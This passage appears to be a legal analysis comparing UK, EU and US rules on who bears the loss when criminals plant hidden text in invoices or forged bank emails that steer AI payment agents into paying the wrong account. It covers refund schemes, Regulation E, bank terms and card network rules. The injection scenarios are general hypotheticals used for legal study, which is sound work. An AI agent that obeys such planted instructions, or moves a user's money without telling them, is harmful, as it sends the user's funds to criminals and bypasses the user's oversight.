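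A name mismatch alone probably does not count as a warning under the standard of caution. It shows that two names differ, which also happens when a builder trades under one name and banks under another, but not how likely fraud is. To rely on a mismatch, a bank would need to add a specific warning about the payment.

A more careful criminal can also avoid the mismatch. The hidden text could state that the builder now collects payments through a company with the same name as the criminal's account. An agent that believed this would enter the new name, and the check would report a match. The check helps when only the account number has been changed, but it does not test whether the named payee is the right one.

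#### Late reporting

A householder who lets an agent pay the bills may not suspect a scam until the builder asks why he has not been paid. As under the 2017 Regulations, an unread entry in the agent's log should not start the duty to report any earlier. A householder who ignored the builder's reminders for months could lose reimbursement, but only if the bank proved gross negligence.

The scheme's final deadline is more generous than the one for unauthorised payments, because its 13 months run from the last payment in the claim, whereas under the 2017 Regulations they normally run from each debit. If an agent sends a criminal £900 a month for 15 months and the householder reports it straight after the last payment, the oldest payments can no longer be refunded as unauthorised, but the scheme, if it applies, covers all 15.

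#### Vulnerable customers

A bank cannot apply the standard of caution or the excess to a vulnerable customer if the vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam. The scheme uses the FCA's definition of a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm.

Payment agents make it harder to assess whether a customer's vulnerability contributed to the scam. If the householder has dementia and uses the agent because paying bills has become too difficult, the family could argue that a healthier person would have approved each payment and might have noticed the new account. The bank could reply that the dementia made no difference, since no customer could have seen the hidden text. The family's argument is better because it takes account of why the householder delegated the task. The regulator expects banks to consider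 each customer's circumstances individually, and a bank that looked only at the moment of payment would miss that reason.

### Who bears the £900?

If the bank deducts the full £100 excess, it pays the householder £800 and recovers £400 from the provider that held the criminal's account. If it waives the excess, it pays £900 and bears the extra £100 itself, because the other provider still owes only £400, half of what the refund would have been with the excess.

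The regulator's guide applies that calculation to every claim. But under Pay.UK's rulebook, which prevails if the two conflict, the bank may not deduct an excess when the victim is vulnerable, so the two providers share the full £900 equally.

| Treatment of the £900 payment | Householder bears | Householder's bank bears | Criminal's provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, with a full refund | £0 | £900 | £0 |
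| Scheme refund with the full excess | £100 | £400 | £400 |
| Scheme refund, excess waived | £0 | £500 | £400 |
| Scheme refund to a vulnerable householder | £0 | £450 | £450 |
| Authorised, but outside the scheme | £900 | £0 | £0 |

In variant C, one of the three scheme refunds should apply. In variant A, the payment was most likely unauthorised, so the bank would bear £900. If a court found it authorised, the householder would bear £900, or no more than £100 if deceiving the agent was enough for the scheme to apply. In variant B, every row of the table is possible. The householder would also bear £900 if the payment was unauthorised but the bank proved intent or gross negligence over the login.

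The receiving provider sometimes freezes the stolen money before the criminal can move it. If the full £100 excess was deducted from the householder's refund and the provider later recovers all £900, each provider gets back its £400 and the householder gets the remaining £100.

The two providers have opposing interests because of these figures. The householder's bank saves £400 or more if an unauthorised payment goes through the scheme instead, because it can then recover part of the cost. The householder loses up to £100 and may wait a week or longer for the money. To obtain the contribution, the bank must confirm in its claim record that the victim authorised the payment. The receiving provider has a strong incentive to dispute this and can use its three business days to argue that the payment was unauthorised or that nobody deceived a consumer, but the householder's bank alone makes the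 decision.

A bank that refuses a doubtful claim risks bearing the whole cost of a refund, because once it has closed the claim, the receiving provider owes nothing, even if the ombudsman later orders a refund. Leaving aside fees and staff time, accepting the claim in variant B costs the bank £400 if it deducts the full excess, while refusing it costs either nothing or at least £800. Refusal is cheaper only if fewer than half of such customers complain and win, which may be the case, since many people never take a rejected claim to the ombudsman. A bank that refunds a payment it accepts is outside the scheme is treated as making a voluntary reimbursement and also bears the whole cost.

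## What does the new EU Payment Services Regulation change?

EU law has had no equivalent of the UK reimbursement scheme. The new Regulation adds a refund for deceived customers, but only where a criminal poses as their bank. It also makes banks pay for some failures of their checks. Those rules may matter more than the refund for people who use payment agents. The examples below assume an invoice for €900.

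### Where the law stands

Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, reached a political deal on 27 November 2025. The legal text followed on 17 April 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the Regulation on 5 May by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

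The Council adopted the Regulation and PSD3 on 29 October by 27 votes to none, according to Council voting results found by the payments specialist Matt Berryman (*Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A news report, the Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), gives 5 November instead. The committee approved the text again on 1 December, and Parliament's schedule lists a final vote of all members for 14 December. The committee's chair said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unamended. The Regulation must then be signed and published in the EU's Official Journal, so as of early December 2026 it is not yet law.

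The starting dates are less clear. According to The Portugal Brief, the Regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, except for an extended check of payees' names, which applies after 27 months. *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, describes a gradual start between 18 and 21 months after publication. If the Regulation is published in January 2027, most of the rules would apply from late 2028 and the name check from spring 2029 under The Portugal Brief's timetable. Under Radiocor's, some rules would apply from summer 2028.

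Until then, PSD2 and the national laws that implement it govern every payment. If a criminal tricks a payment agent in 2027, the customer will still rely on those rules.

### Refunds when a criminal poses as the bank

According to The Portugal Brief, Article 59 of the Regulation requires a bank to refund the full amount when a consumer "was manipulated" by a fraudster posing as the bank through a channel that appears to belong to it, such as its phone number or email address. Typically, the victim gets a call that shows the bank's real number, hears that their account is under attack, and moves the money to a "safe" account.

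The customer must report the fraud to the police and notify the bank without undue delay after realising what happened. The bank has 15 business days from receiving both the notice and the police report to pay, or to explain in writing why it refuses and where the customer can complain. It can refuse only if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence.

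The bank bears the burden of proof. Before it concludes that a customer was grossly negligent, it must invite the customer to explain and take the explanation into account, and it cannot treat silence alone as proof. It also cannot expect the customer to provide information that a consumer could not reasonably have. This rule would help a customer who used an agent, because the bank could not expect an ordinary person to produce the supplier's logs or explain why a language model chose a payee.

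This protection is still weaker than what customers have for unauthorised payments. The Court of Justice held in October that a bank suspecting gross negligence must refund an unauthorised payment first and sue afterwards. Under Article 59, by contrast, the bank can refuse the refund and leave the customer to complain. An EU customer who could plausibly describe a payment either way would do better to say that it was unauthorised.

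Article 59 covers only fraud in which criminals pose as the customer's own bank. A payment to someone who pretended to be a relative, a police officer, a courier or an investment adviser still counts as authorised, and the customer bears the loss under the general rules. The criminals who deceived Mrs Philipp claimed to be working with the authorities, so a customer in her position would probably not be reimbursed under Article 59.

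| | UK reimbursement scheme | Article 59 of the EU Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptions covered | Most kinds of APP fraud | A criminal posing as the customer's bank |
| Customers covered | Individuals, microenterprises and small charities | Consumers |
| Largest refund | £85,000 per claim | The full amount |
| Excess | Up to £100 | None |
| Normal time limit | Five business days | 15 business days after the notice and police report |
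| Who pays | The two payment providers, half each | The customer's bank, which can recover from an online platform in some cases |

A victim of bank impersonation who loses €200,000 would do better under the EU rule than under the UK scheme. But a customer who pays a forged invoice from a builder gets most of the money back in the UK. Article 59 gives an EU customer nothing in that case, because the criminal poses as the builder or supplies false instructions rather than impersonating the bank.

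### Does it matter if the criminal poses as the bank to the agent?

A criminal who knows that an agent reads a customer's documents could hide text in one of them that looks like a message from the bank. A builder's invoice, for example, might contain a notice that the bank has frozen the builder's account and that payments must go to another one. The criminal is pretending to be the bank, but a builder's invoice is not a communication channel attributed to the bank, so Article 59 would not apply even if the customer, rather than the agent, had read the notice.

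A forged email is a more difficult case. Suppose a criminal fakes the bank's address and writes to an inbox that the agent monitors, and the agent moves €900 to a "safe" account without telling anyone. Because the email uses a channel attributed to the bank, the refund depends on whether a *consumer* "was manipulated", but the customer never saw the email and believed nothing false.

The UK scheme has the same difficulty, but an EU customer cannot use the analogy with a charity whose treasurer is fooled, because EU payment law defines a consumer as an individual acting outside any business. Article 59 most naturally reads as covering a person who was fooled.

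The customer could reply that the rule is meant to make banks responsible when criminals impersonate them, and that using the bank's name made the deception succeed here just as it does in a phone call. The argument has some appeal, particularly since the Court of Justice interprets payment law in favour of a high level of consumer protection. But the lawmakers deliberately limited the refund to one type of fraud, and a court might hesitate to extend it.

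The customer has a stronger claim if the agent passes the deception on to her. Suppose the agent summarises the forged email as "your bank wants you to move your savings today", and she approves the transfer. The criminal has then manipulated a person, although the message came through software. If her husband had taken a call from the criminal and repeated it to her, few people would deny that the criminal had deceived her. She should get the refund unless the bank can show that she was grossly negligent.

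Hidden text might also cause the bank's own agent to tell the householder that the bank has verified the new account, in the same app where the householder normally gets genuine messages. The bank would argue that the criminal impersonated the builder, not the bank. The householder would answer that the false assurance came in the bank's name and through its most trusted channel.

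## Is the same payment unauthorised under US law?

American customers have neither the UK's refund scheme for scam victims nor the EU's planned refund for bank impersonation, so whether they get their money back depends almost entirely on whether the payment was unauthorised. Regulation E protects customers well against thieves, but under one of its exceptions, a customer who gives an AI agent their login may bear the whole loss. The examples below assume a $900 invoice and an agent with permission to pay household bills under $1,000.

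### What counts as an unauthorised transfer

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, including debit card payments and transfers through person-to-person payment apps. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the federal agency responsible for the regulation. Under the definition in its guidance, *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

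In the invoice case, the householder received no benefit, because the builder is still unpaid. US law also helps the householder by requiring *actual* authority, whereas a UK bank can sometimes rely on the appearance of authority.

However, the definition excludes three kinds of transfer:

- transfers by someone to whom the consumer furnished the means of access to the account
- transfers in which the consumer took part in a fraud
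- transfers by the bank itself or its employee

The regulation calls the means of access an "access device", which can be a card, a code or a username and password.

Carelessness matters much less in the US than in the UK or the EU. Banks cannot use negligence to increase a customer's liability, so a customer who writes a PIN on a debit card owes no more than one who memorised it. A US bank would therefore gain nothing by calling the householder in variant B grossly negligent for sharing the login. It would instead argue that the householder furnished the login to someone, however carefully.

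### How much the customer can lose

If a transfer was unauthorised, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sets out the limits.

| When the customer reports | Someone lost or stole the access device | No loss or theft of an access device |
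|---|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | Up to $50 | $0 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing an unauthorised transfer | Up to $500 | $0 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus transfers made after the 60 days and before the report | Transfers made after the 60 days and before the report |

The bank can charge the higher amounts only for transfers that an earlier report would have prevented. Suppose a customer knows on Monday that a thief has taken her card but reports it on Friday. She can owe $500 if the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, but only $150 if the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday.

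Nobody lost or stole the login in the invoice case, so the right-hand column should apply, and a householder who reports in time should owe nothing. A householder who misses the 60-day deadline can lose money. Suppose an agent makes unauthorised payments of $900 to a criminal on the tenth of each month from January to May, and the bank sends the first statement on 31 January. If the householder reports them on 20 May, the bank must refund the first three payments ($2,700) but may refuse to refund the last two ($1,800).

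That deadline is a problem for people who delegate to an agent, because it runs from the day the bank sends the statement, whether or not anyone reads it. A customer who also lets the agent check the statements could miss it without noticing anything wrong. Banks must allow extra time in extenuating circumstances, but relying on software is a much weaker excuse than the official examples, which are a hospital stay and extended travel.

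Customers may also wait longer for their money than in the UK. Regulation E requires a bank to investigate promptly and correct an error within one business day of finding it, but normally allows ten business days for the investigation, or 45 days if the bank provisionally credits the account in the meantime. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

### The exception for someone the customer let in

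When a customer gives another person an access device, transfers by that person do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under an official comment on the regulation, this applies even if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the customer gave. The customer is fully liable for those transfers until the customer tells the bank.

In the earlier example, a woman lent her brother a card for groceries and he bought a £900 television. In the UK, she could at least argue that her consent did not cover the television. With an American debit card, her private limit would not matter, because she gave him the card. If the exception applies to AI agents, whether permission to pay "household bills" covers a payment to a criminal would not matter either.

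The exception does not protect banks when a criminal obtained the access by fraud or robbery. In the bureau's view, a customer who reads a password to a caller posing as the bank has not *furnished* it. The bureau takes the same view when a customer willingly shares account details with a merchant or lender and a hacker steals them from that company. The bureau published this guidance as a compliance aid, so it does not bind courts as the regulation does.

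### Does the exception apply to an AI agent?

#### Is software a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so a program cannot be one. This rarely helps the customer, because an organisation usually runs the program. If the householder types the login into a service on an AI company's servers, the householder has given access to the company, which is a person under the rule.

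The answer may differ if the agent runs on the householder's own computer and no company ever holds the login, because the householder has then not furnished it to anyone. The bank would instead have to argue that the householder made the payment, using the program as a tool.

The bank might find support in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts that most states have adopted. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for American retail banks, notes that the Act recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no individual reviewed what they did. But the Act covers how contracts are made, not who is liable for bank transfers. The householder could also reply that the criminal was the one using the tool, because the criminal's text determined which account was paid.

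#### Is the criminal the person who was given access?

The householder gave access to the AI company, not to the criminal. The exception covers only transfers that the person with access initiated, so the dispute is about whether the company or the criminal initiated this payment.

One of the bureau's examples supports the householder's case. A customer gives a payment company their debit card details to set up a mobile wallet. A fraudster then hacks into the customer's phone and uses the wallet to send money. The bureau treats the transfer as unauthorised, although the customer supplied the card details willingly and the fraudster may never have seen them. A criminal who steers an AI agent with hidden text similarly uses access that the customer gave to somebody else.

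The bank can answer that the hacker operated the wallet himself, whereas the criminal in the invoice case only sent a document that the agent acted on. If the householder had given the login to a co-worker who believed a forged invoice, the co-worker would have initiated the payment, and the householder would bear the loss.

Both arguments are reasonable, and the method of attack should affect which one succeeds. If the hidden text falsely states that the builder has changed banks, the agent is like the deceived co-worker, and the bank has the better case. If the text takes over the agent and makes it send repeated payments, the householder's comparison with the hacked phone is much closer. An instruction to pay a different account this once, as in the invoice case, falls between the two but probably favours the bank, because the agent was still doing the task it was given the login for.

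The bureau's view of fraud can leave the more careful customer worse off. Suppose a criminal advertises a fake bill-paying agent, collects a householder's login and takes $900. The payment is unauthorised because fraud induced the householder to share the login. If the householder instead chooses a reputable company's agent and a criminal tricks it into paying them $900, the householder may have to bear the loss.

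#### Does the exception apply when the bank supplied the agent?

The exception does not apply in variant A, because the householder gave no access to anyone outside the bank. The bank would have to rely on a different exclusion, for transfers that the bank itself initiated. If its software chose the payee and sent the money, the transfer may not count as "unauthorised".

This exclusion would not normally free the bank from liability. The exclusion in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers an "error committed by a financial institution", which suggests that Congress expected other rules to deal with banks' mistakes. Regulation E also requires banks to correct *incorrect* transfers, and the $50 and $500 limits apply only to unauthorised ones, so the householder should get back the full $900. Contracts may help too. In its online user agreement, Citi (2026) accepts liability, with exceptions,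 if it does not complete a transfer "on time or in the correct amount".

The bank's best reply is that the householder initiated the payment by telling the software to pay the bills, and that the software did so. That would make the transfer neither unauthorised nor incorrect. The argument is weak because the householder asked the bank to pay the builder and the builder received nothing. No court seems to have ruled on it.

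An AI company can have the same duties as a bank. According to the bureau, a company is a financial institution under Regulation E if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. A supplier whose agent pays from the supplier's own wallet could therefore have to investigate the householder's claim itself.

### What the banks' own advisers think

*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, calls the dispute between customer and bank "largely settled". In Goodwin's view, a customer who shares a login with an AI agent bears the loss just as if they had shared it with a person. The exceptions are where the customer had already told the bank to end the access, or where the bank did not follow its own security procedures. Goodwin sees more uncertainty in disputes between users and the companies that supply agents, such as when an agent books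 a flight connection too short for the passenger to clear customs.

Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, written for the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns banks that they may bear the loss. Lande imagines an agent that orders 260 chicken nuggets with a customer's debit card, and asks whether the customer authorised the purchase. Lande notes that the customer would have to show that the nuggets were of no benefit to them. Lande also asks whether the customer could claim that fraud induced them to trust the agent.

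The Consumer Bankers Association leaves the question open in a paper that followed a symposium with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. It says consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, but asks whether authorising an agent counts as providing an access device, and what happens if the agent exceeds its authority or a criminal compromises it.

Goodwin is probably right about agents that make mistakes, because the official comment makes customers liable when someone they gave access to their account goes beyond what they authorised. That is also the best answer to Lande, who does not discuss this exception. Lande's suggestion about fraud is weak when the supplier is honest, since a product's mistakes are not fraud. But Goodwin does not consider a criminal who manipulates the agent, and the flight example does not help there. The association is right to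 treat that case as unsettled, and its doubt carries some weight because its members would benefit from Goodwin's answer.

### Wires and business accounts

Regulation E does not protect business accounts. Goodwin explains that state law, through Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. If a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if it was unauthorised.

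The UK gives microenterprises the same protection as consumers, but in the US the small business in RUSI's original example would probably bear the loss if its agent used the right login and passed the agreed checks. Citi's agreement goes further by having business customers accept responsibility for unauthorised access with their credentials, whether by employees or outsiders.

A New York lawsuit challenges the idea that consumer wires fall entirely outside the federal rules. The state's attorney general sued Citibank in January 2024, alleging that it had failed to protect or repay customers whose accounts scammers had emptied. In January 2025 a federal judge allowed the main claim to continue, holding that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's exclusion for wires covers the transfer between banks but not the customer's electronic instruction to debit the account. Citibank received permission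 that year to appeal on that point to the federal appeals court.

If the judge's reading prevails, consumers could claim refunds for wires that criminals order with stolen logins. It would be less help to customers who use AI agents, because the exception for furnished access would still apply.

### How the big banks responded

#### October: keeping agents out

The largest US banks began by blocking outside agents. Meta's launch of Muse, an AI personal assistant, in September 2026 added to banks' worries about software that could move customers' money. CNBC reported on 13 October that JPMorgan Chase was blocking Muse and another agent, Instinct, from accessing accounts directly, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). JPMorgan cited the risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Albu reports that the bank is building its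 own tools to protect customers and will not admit outside agents until those tools are ready.

Citi and Bank of America had set their own limits by mid-October. Bank of America also said it was working with suppliers of agents so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. On 27 October it asked customers not to share their banking passwords with AI assistants. The banks may have a commercial motive as well as a security one, since agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

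#### November: changing the contracts

In November the banks used their contracts to address who is responsible for what AI agents do. PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and 송 reports that Citizens emailed customers that week, warning them that they were responsible for everything an AI assistant did. Citi's new terms appeared the same week, and a spokesperson said the bank wanted to make clear that customers who let outside agents into their accounts are responsible for the activity that follows.

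In its new Section H, Citi cautions customers against using outside agents. If they use one anyway, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". Citi accepts no duty to check whether the agent followed its instructions, and customers must monitor the agent themselves. The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

Wells Fargo's changes to its online access agreement took effect on 24 November. In its customer summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank says that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank also reserves the right to block some tools. Customers who let another person into their accounts are responsible for what that person does there, including through Wells Fargo's own AI tools.

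The 21 May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated transactions by a customer's representatives as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", and made the customer solely responsible for them "unless prohibited by applicable law". According to 송, the November version counts AI agents among those representatives.

#### Citi's clause on leaked logins

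Citi's terms also say that if a customer gives an agent a login that is then "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi will treat anything anyone does with it as authorised by the customer, even if that person is a criminal who never had the customer's permission.

Suppose a customer gives a login to an AI company in March, a hacker steals it from the company's servers in June, and the hacker sends himself $900. Under Citi's clause, that payment would count as authorised by the customer.

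Citi's agreement makes customers responsible, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", when an agent misreads its instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. The sentence on leaked logins has no such exception. A customer who read the agreement carefully could conclude that the law offers no help after a leak, although that is probably where it helps most.

### Can a bank's terms override the law?

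The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers sign away the rights it gives them. According to the bureau's guidance, an agreement cannot restrict those rights further than the law does, and including such a term violates the Act. Benton adds that a bank cannot use an agreement to make a consumer liable for more than the regulation allows.

How well Citi's terms hold up therefore depends on what happened to the customer's money:

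- **The agent makes a mistake or exceeds its authority.** Citi's terms add little, because the official comment already makes the customer liable, assuming the exception applies to agents. The customer's liability should still end once the customer tells Citi to stop the agent, although Section H does not mention this.
- **A criminal manipulates the agent.** Citi's terms cannot settle whether the criminal or the agent's supplier initiated the payment. If it was the criminal, the saving phrase should preserve the customer's right to a refund.
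- **A criminal steals the login from the agent's supplier.** The clause conflicts directly with the bureau's guidance, under which a payment by someone who hacked a third party for a customer's details is unauthorised. This part of the agreement is the most likely to fail.

Citi could argue that the clause waives no right, because customers give third parties actual authority by agreeing to Section H. The bureau accepts that customers can give such authority. But actual authority normally means that the customer chose to let somebody act, and it would be very strange to find that a customer had chosen to let any future thief take money from the account.

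Such wording cannot be decisive, as another part of Citi's agreement shows. Citi considers any access with a customer's credentials "duly authorized", whoever is using them. Taken literally, that would include a burglar who found the customer's password, but Regulation E plainly protects the customer in that case. If that provision cannot make a thief an authorised user, the new one should not be able to either.

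An unenforceable clause can still save a bank money, because many customers will believe it and never complain. The clause may also take a long time to reach a court. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and rules out class actions, so a customer with a $900 claim might win without setting a precedent for other customers.

### What regulators have said

Regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on agents, according to Albu. Officials also thought the law might need to be clearer about how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. The Federal Reserve declined to comment.

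However, Albu was writing on 19 October, before the new terms appeared. Regulators who welcomed banks keeping agents out had not necessarily agreed that customers should bear the loss when an agent gets in. 송 reported on 21 November that no US government agency had taken a public position on the terms and that neither courts nor regulators appeared to have tested them. New legislation does not seem close. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association thought immediate government action was unlikely and suggested that the industry consider writing its own rules.

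### The three variants in dollars

The amounts below apply if the householder has a consumer account, paid by an ordinary electronic transfer rather than a wire, and reports the payment promptly. A separate law covers credit cards.

| What happened | Householder bears | Bank bears | How clear is the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A: the bank's own agent pays the criminal | $0 | $900 | Probable, as a bank error |
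| Variant B: an outside agent, using the householder's login, follows the hidden text | $900 | $0 | Uncertain; the exception for furnished access probably applies |
| Variant B, changed: a hacker steals the login from the agent's supplier and makes the payment | $0 | $900 | Fairly clear, despite terms like Citi's |
| Variant C: the householder approves the payment on a screen | $900 | $0 | Clear |

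In variant A, the householder has a strong claim in all three jurisdictions. UK and EU law would probably treat the payment as unauthorised, while in the US the better argument is that the bank made an error.

The US differs most on Variant B. A UK customer can argue that the payment was outside the permission they gave, and that the bank failed to require strong authentication. Under Regulation E, the exception for furnished access probably defeats the first argument, and the second has no equivalent. But if a court accepted that the criminal initiated the payment, the householder would bear none of the loss.

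A customer in variant B can limit the loss by acting quickly. Suppose a manipulated agent is set to send a criminal $900 a day for 30 days, and the customer notices on day ten and tells the bank to stop the agent. Even if the exception applies, the customer should bear only the first ten payments, or $9,000, and the bank would bear any of the remaining $18,000 that it let through.

In variant C, the householder personally approved the payment, so it does not meet the definition of an unauthorised transfer. The bureau's guidance protects people tricked into revealing a login, but not people tricked into sending money. If the householder approved the payment in the agent's app and the agent then logged in to make it, the bank could also rely on the exception for furnished access. In this situation, the UK reimbursement scheme would refund all but £100 of a £900 payment. The American householder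 would have to recover the $900 from the criminal or from the company that supplied the agent.

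## Can the loss be passed to card networks, merchants or the agent's supplier?

Whoever bears the £900 loss first may be able to pass it on. Card issuers routinely do this by taking the money back from the seller's side. Banks that refund a transfer have fewer ways to recover the money, and a customer whose bank refuses a refund may have only the agent's supplier left to claim against.

### How a card dispute moves the money

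A card purchase normally involves two banks. The issuer provides the customer's card, and the acquirer processes payments for the merchant. Visa's *Chargebacks*, a guide for merchants, explains what happens when a customer disputes a payment. The issuer reviews the claim and may refund the customer while it investigates. The acquirer tells the merchant, who can reply with evidence such as receipts and delivery records. If the issuer then accepts the claim, the customer keeps the refund and the money comes out of the merchant's account. This reversal is called a chargeback. Apgar (2026), in *Chargebacks*, a report sponsored by Mastercard, puts the value of chargebacks in 2025 at $34 billion.

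If the merchant cannot pay, the acquirer bears the loss. If the issuer has confirmed the customer's identity through 3-D Secure, the standard security check for online card payments, the issuer normally bears the loss from fraud. The merchant's side still bears the loss when goods never arrive or are not as described.

Push payments have no equivalent of chargeback. Merchants accept chargebacks as a condition of taking cards, and acquirers cover those that merchants can't pay. Someone who receives a transfer has agreed to nothing similar, and a criminal usually empties the account before the victim complains. The sending bank can ask for the money back but cannot take it. The UK scheme splits the cost of a refund 50:50 between two providers but takes nothing from the criminal. Direct debits are different because the payee collects them. In the UK, the customer's bank refunds a wrongly collected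 direct debit and reclaims the money from the organisation that collected it.

Customers have even less protection if an agent pays in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the American law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website instantly without human involvement and has no chargebacks. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they usually do so only when a court or government agency asks.

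### What the card networks' agent rules cover

#### Visa

Visa's rulebook of 24 October 2026 has a section on companies whose agents pay by card. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that sells dispute services to merchants, the agent's provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and check their identity, and the agent may buy only within criteria that the cardholder set. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes Rule 4.1.23.10, which makes the cardholder responsible for any action the provider takes "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

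Neither account mentions an exception for manipulation. Read literally, the rule would make the householder responsible for a payment that a criminal's hidden text caused. But Visa's rules bind the banks and companies in its network and cannot remove the householder's legal rights. UK and EU issuers must refund unauthorised payments regardless of the network's rules, and US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. An issuer could still cite the rule as evidence that the payment was authorised. Visa has not explained how much weight issuers should give the rule.

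A provider whose agent ignores the cardholder's criteria breaks Visa's rules, and Visa can disqualify it. Chargeflow found no rule that makes the provider pay for the loss. Goodwin says that following the network's rules will probably protect a provider from network penalties, but not from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

#### Mastercard

Mastercard's Agent Pay programme gives each registered agent its own card token and records what the buyer wanted. FBT Gibbons notes that Mastercard's public transaction rules do not mention agents. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) found nothing about disputes in Mastercard's published principles for agent payments or in its September announcement of new Agent Pay services. Payments by a manipulated agent therefore fall under the ordinary dispute rules, and the issuer typically bears fraud losses on authenticated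 token payments.

Those rules work well when a thief uses a stolen card, but a payment by a manipulated agent is harder to classify because the agent's credentials are genuine. Worldpay, which processes card payments, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the division of losses between merchant, issuer and agent platform is largely unresolved outside straightforward fraud.

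#### American Express

American Express has gone further by promising to cover agents' mistakes. In April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection as a future benefit. Under the terms set out in *The next generation of commerce*, the protection will apply to US credit cards that American Express issues itself. The agent must be registered and must send American Express a record, authenticated by the customer, of what the customer wanted. If the purchase differs from that record, the customer must first try to return the goods where possible, and can then claim the full amount and other reasonable charges resulting from the error.

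The terms set no condition about why the agent departed from the customer's wishes, so they could cover a manipulated agent as well as a confused one. The result would depend on how precise the record was. If it named the builder, a payment to anyone else would clearly depart from it. If it allowed "household bills under $1,000", American Express might argue that the payment complied. The company can also reject claims based on subjective requests, such as for the "best" product.

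American Express has not said whether it would bear the cost itself or recover it from the merchant. It usually deals with both the cardholder and the merchant, so it can make such a promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard, whose networks include thousands of banks. It also has a commercial reason to do so, as Luke Gebb, the executive responsible for innovation, told Fortune (2026) that agents will improve and that customers who trust them will bring more payments to the network.

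The first agent service to use the company's new system is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November. The wallet relies on prevention by requiring the customer to approve every purchase. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reported on 4 December that purchases keep the card's protections, but did not mention Agent Purchase Protection.

### The invoice case as a card payment

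Suppose the builder's invoice includes a link for paying by card. The hidden text sends the agent instead to the payment page of a criminal who has opened a merchant account under a similar name. The agent pays £900, and the criminal withdraws the money and disappears.

| How the agent paid | What the householder reports | Who probably bears the £900 |
|---|---|---|
| It typed in the card details, with no further check | A payment they did not authorise | The criminal's acquirer |
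| It used a registered token, with authentication | A payment they did not authorise | The householder's card issuer |
| Either method | A purchase for which they received nothing | The criminal's acquirer |
| Either method, and the issuer rejects the claim | Either complaint | The householder |

When the payment uses a token, the householder's description of the problem can therefore determine which bank pays. The issuer chooses the dispute category, and it saves £900 by treating the payment as a purchase that the merchant never fulfilled. That category is an awkward fit, because the householder never meant to buy anything from the criminal. But it could help in variant C, where the householder approved the payment on a screen and would struggle to call it unauthorised.

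The same trick can also cost an honest retailer money. Suppose the hidden text makes the agent order £900 of power tools for delivery to the criminal's address, and the tools cost the retailer £600. If the issuer charges the payment back, the retailer returns the £900 without recovering the tools, so it loses £600 plus a dispute fee. If authentication leaves the fraud loss with the issuer, the issuer loses £900 and the retailer keeps its £300 margin. If the issuer decides that the householder authorised the purchase, the householder loses £900.

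Disputes can cost a merchant more than the money it returns. Visa monitors merchants in several regions, including the US and the EU, if their fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of online card sales and number at least 1,500 a month. In a hypothetical example from Chargeflow, customers dispute 0.6% of a merchant's ordinary orders and 6% of those placed by agents. If agents place a fifth of all orders, the overall rate is 1.68%. Goodwin thinks large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk of disputes over an agent's authority to the agent platform, while smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

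US credit card customers also have more protection against an agent's mistakes than debit card customers do. Goodwin notes that a credit card payment is authorised if the person making it had even *apparent* authority, so a payment by an agent that exceeded its instructions could count as authorised. But customers can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some customers to use this right simply because they dislike what the agent chose, and the merchant would usually bear that loss.

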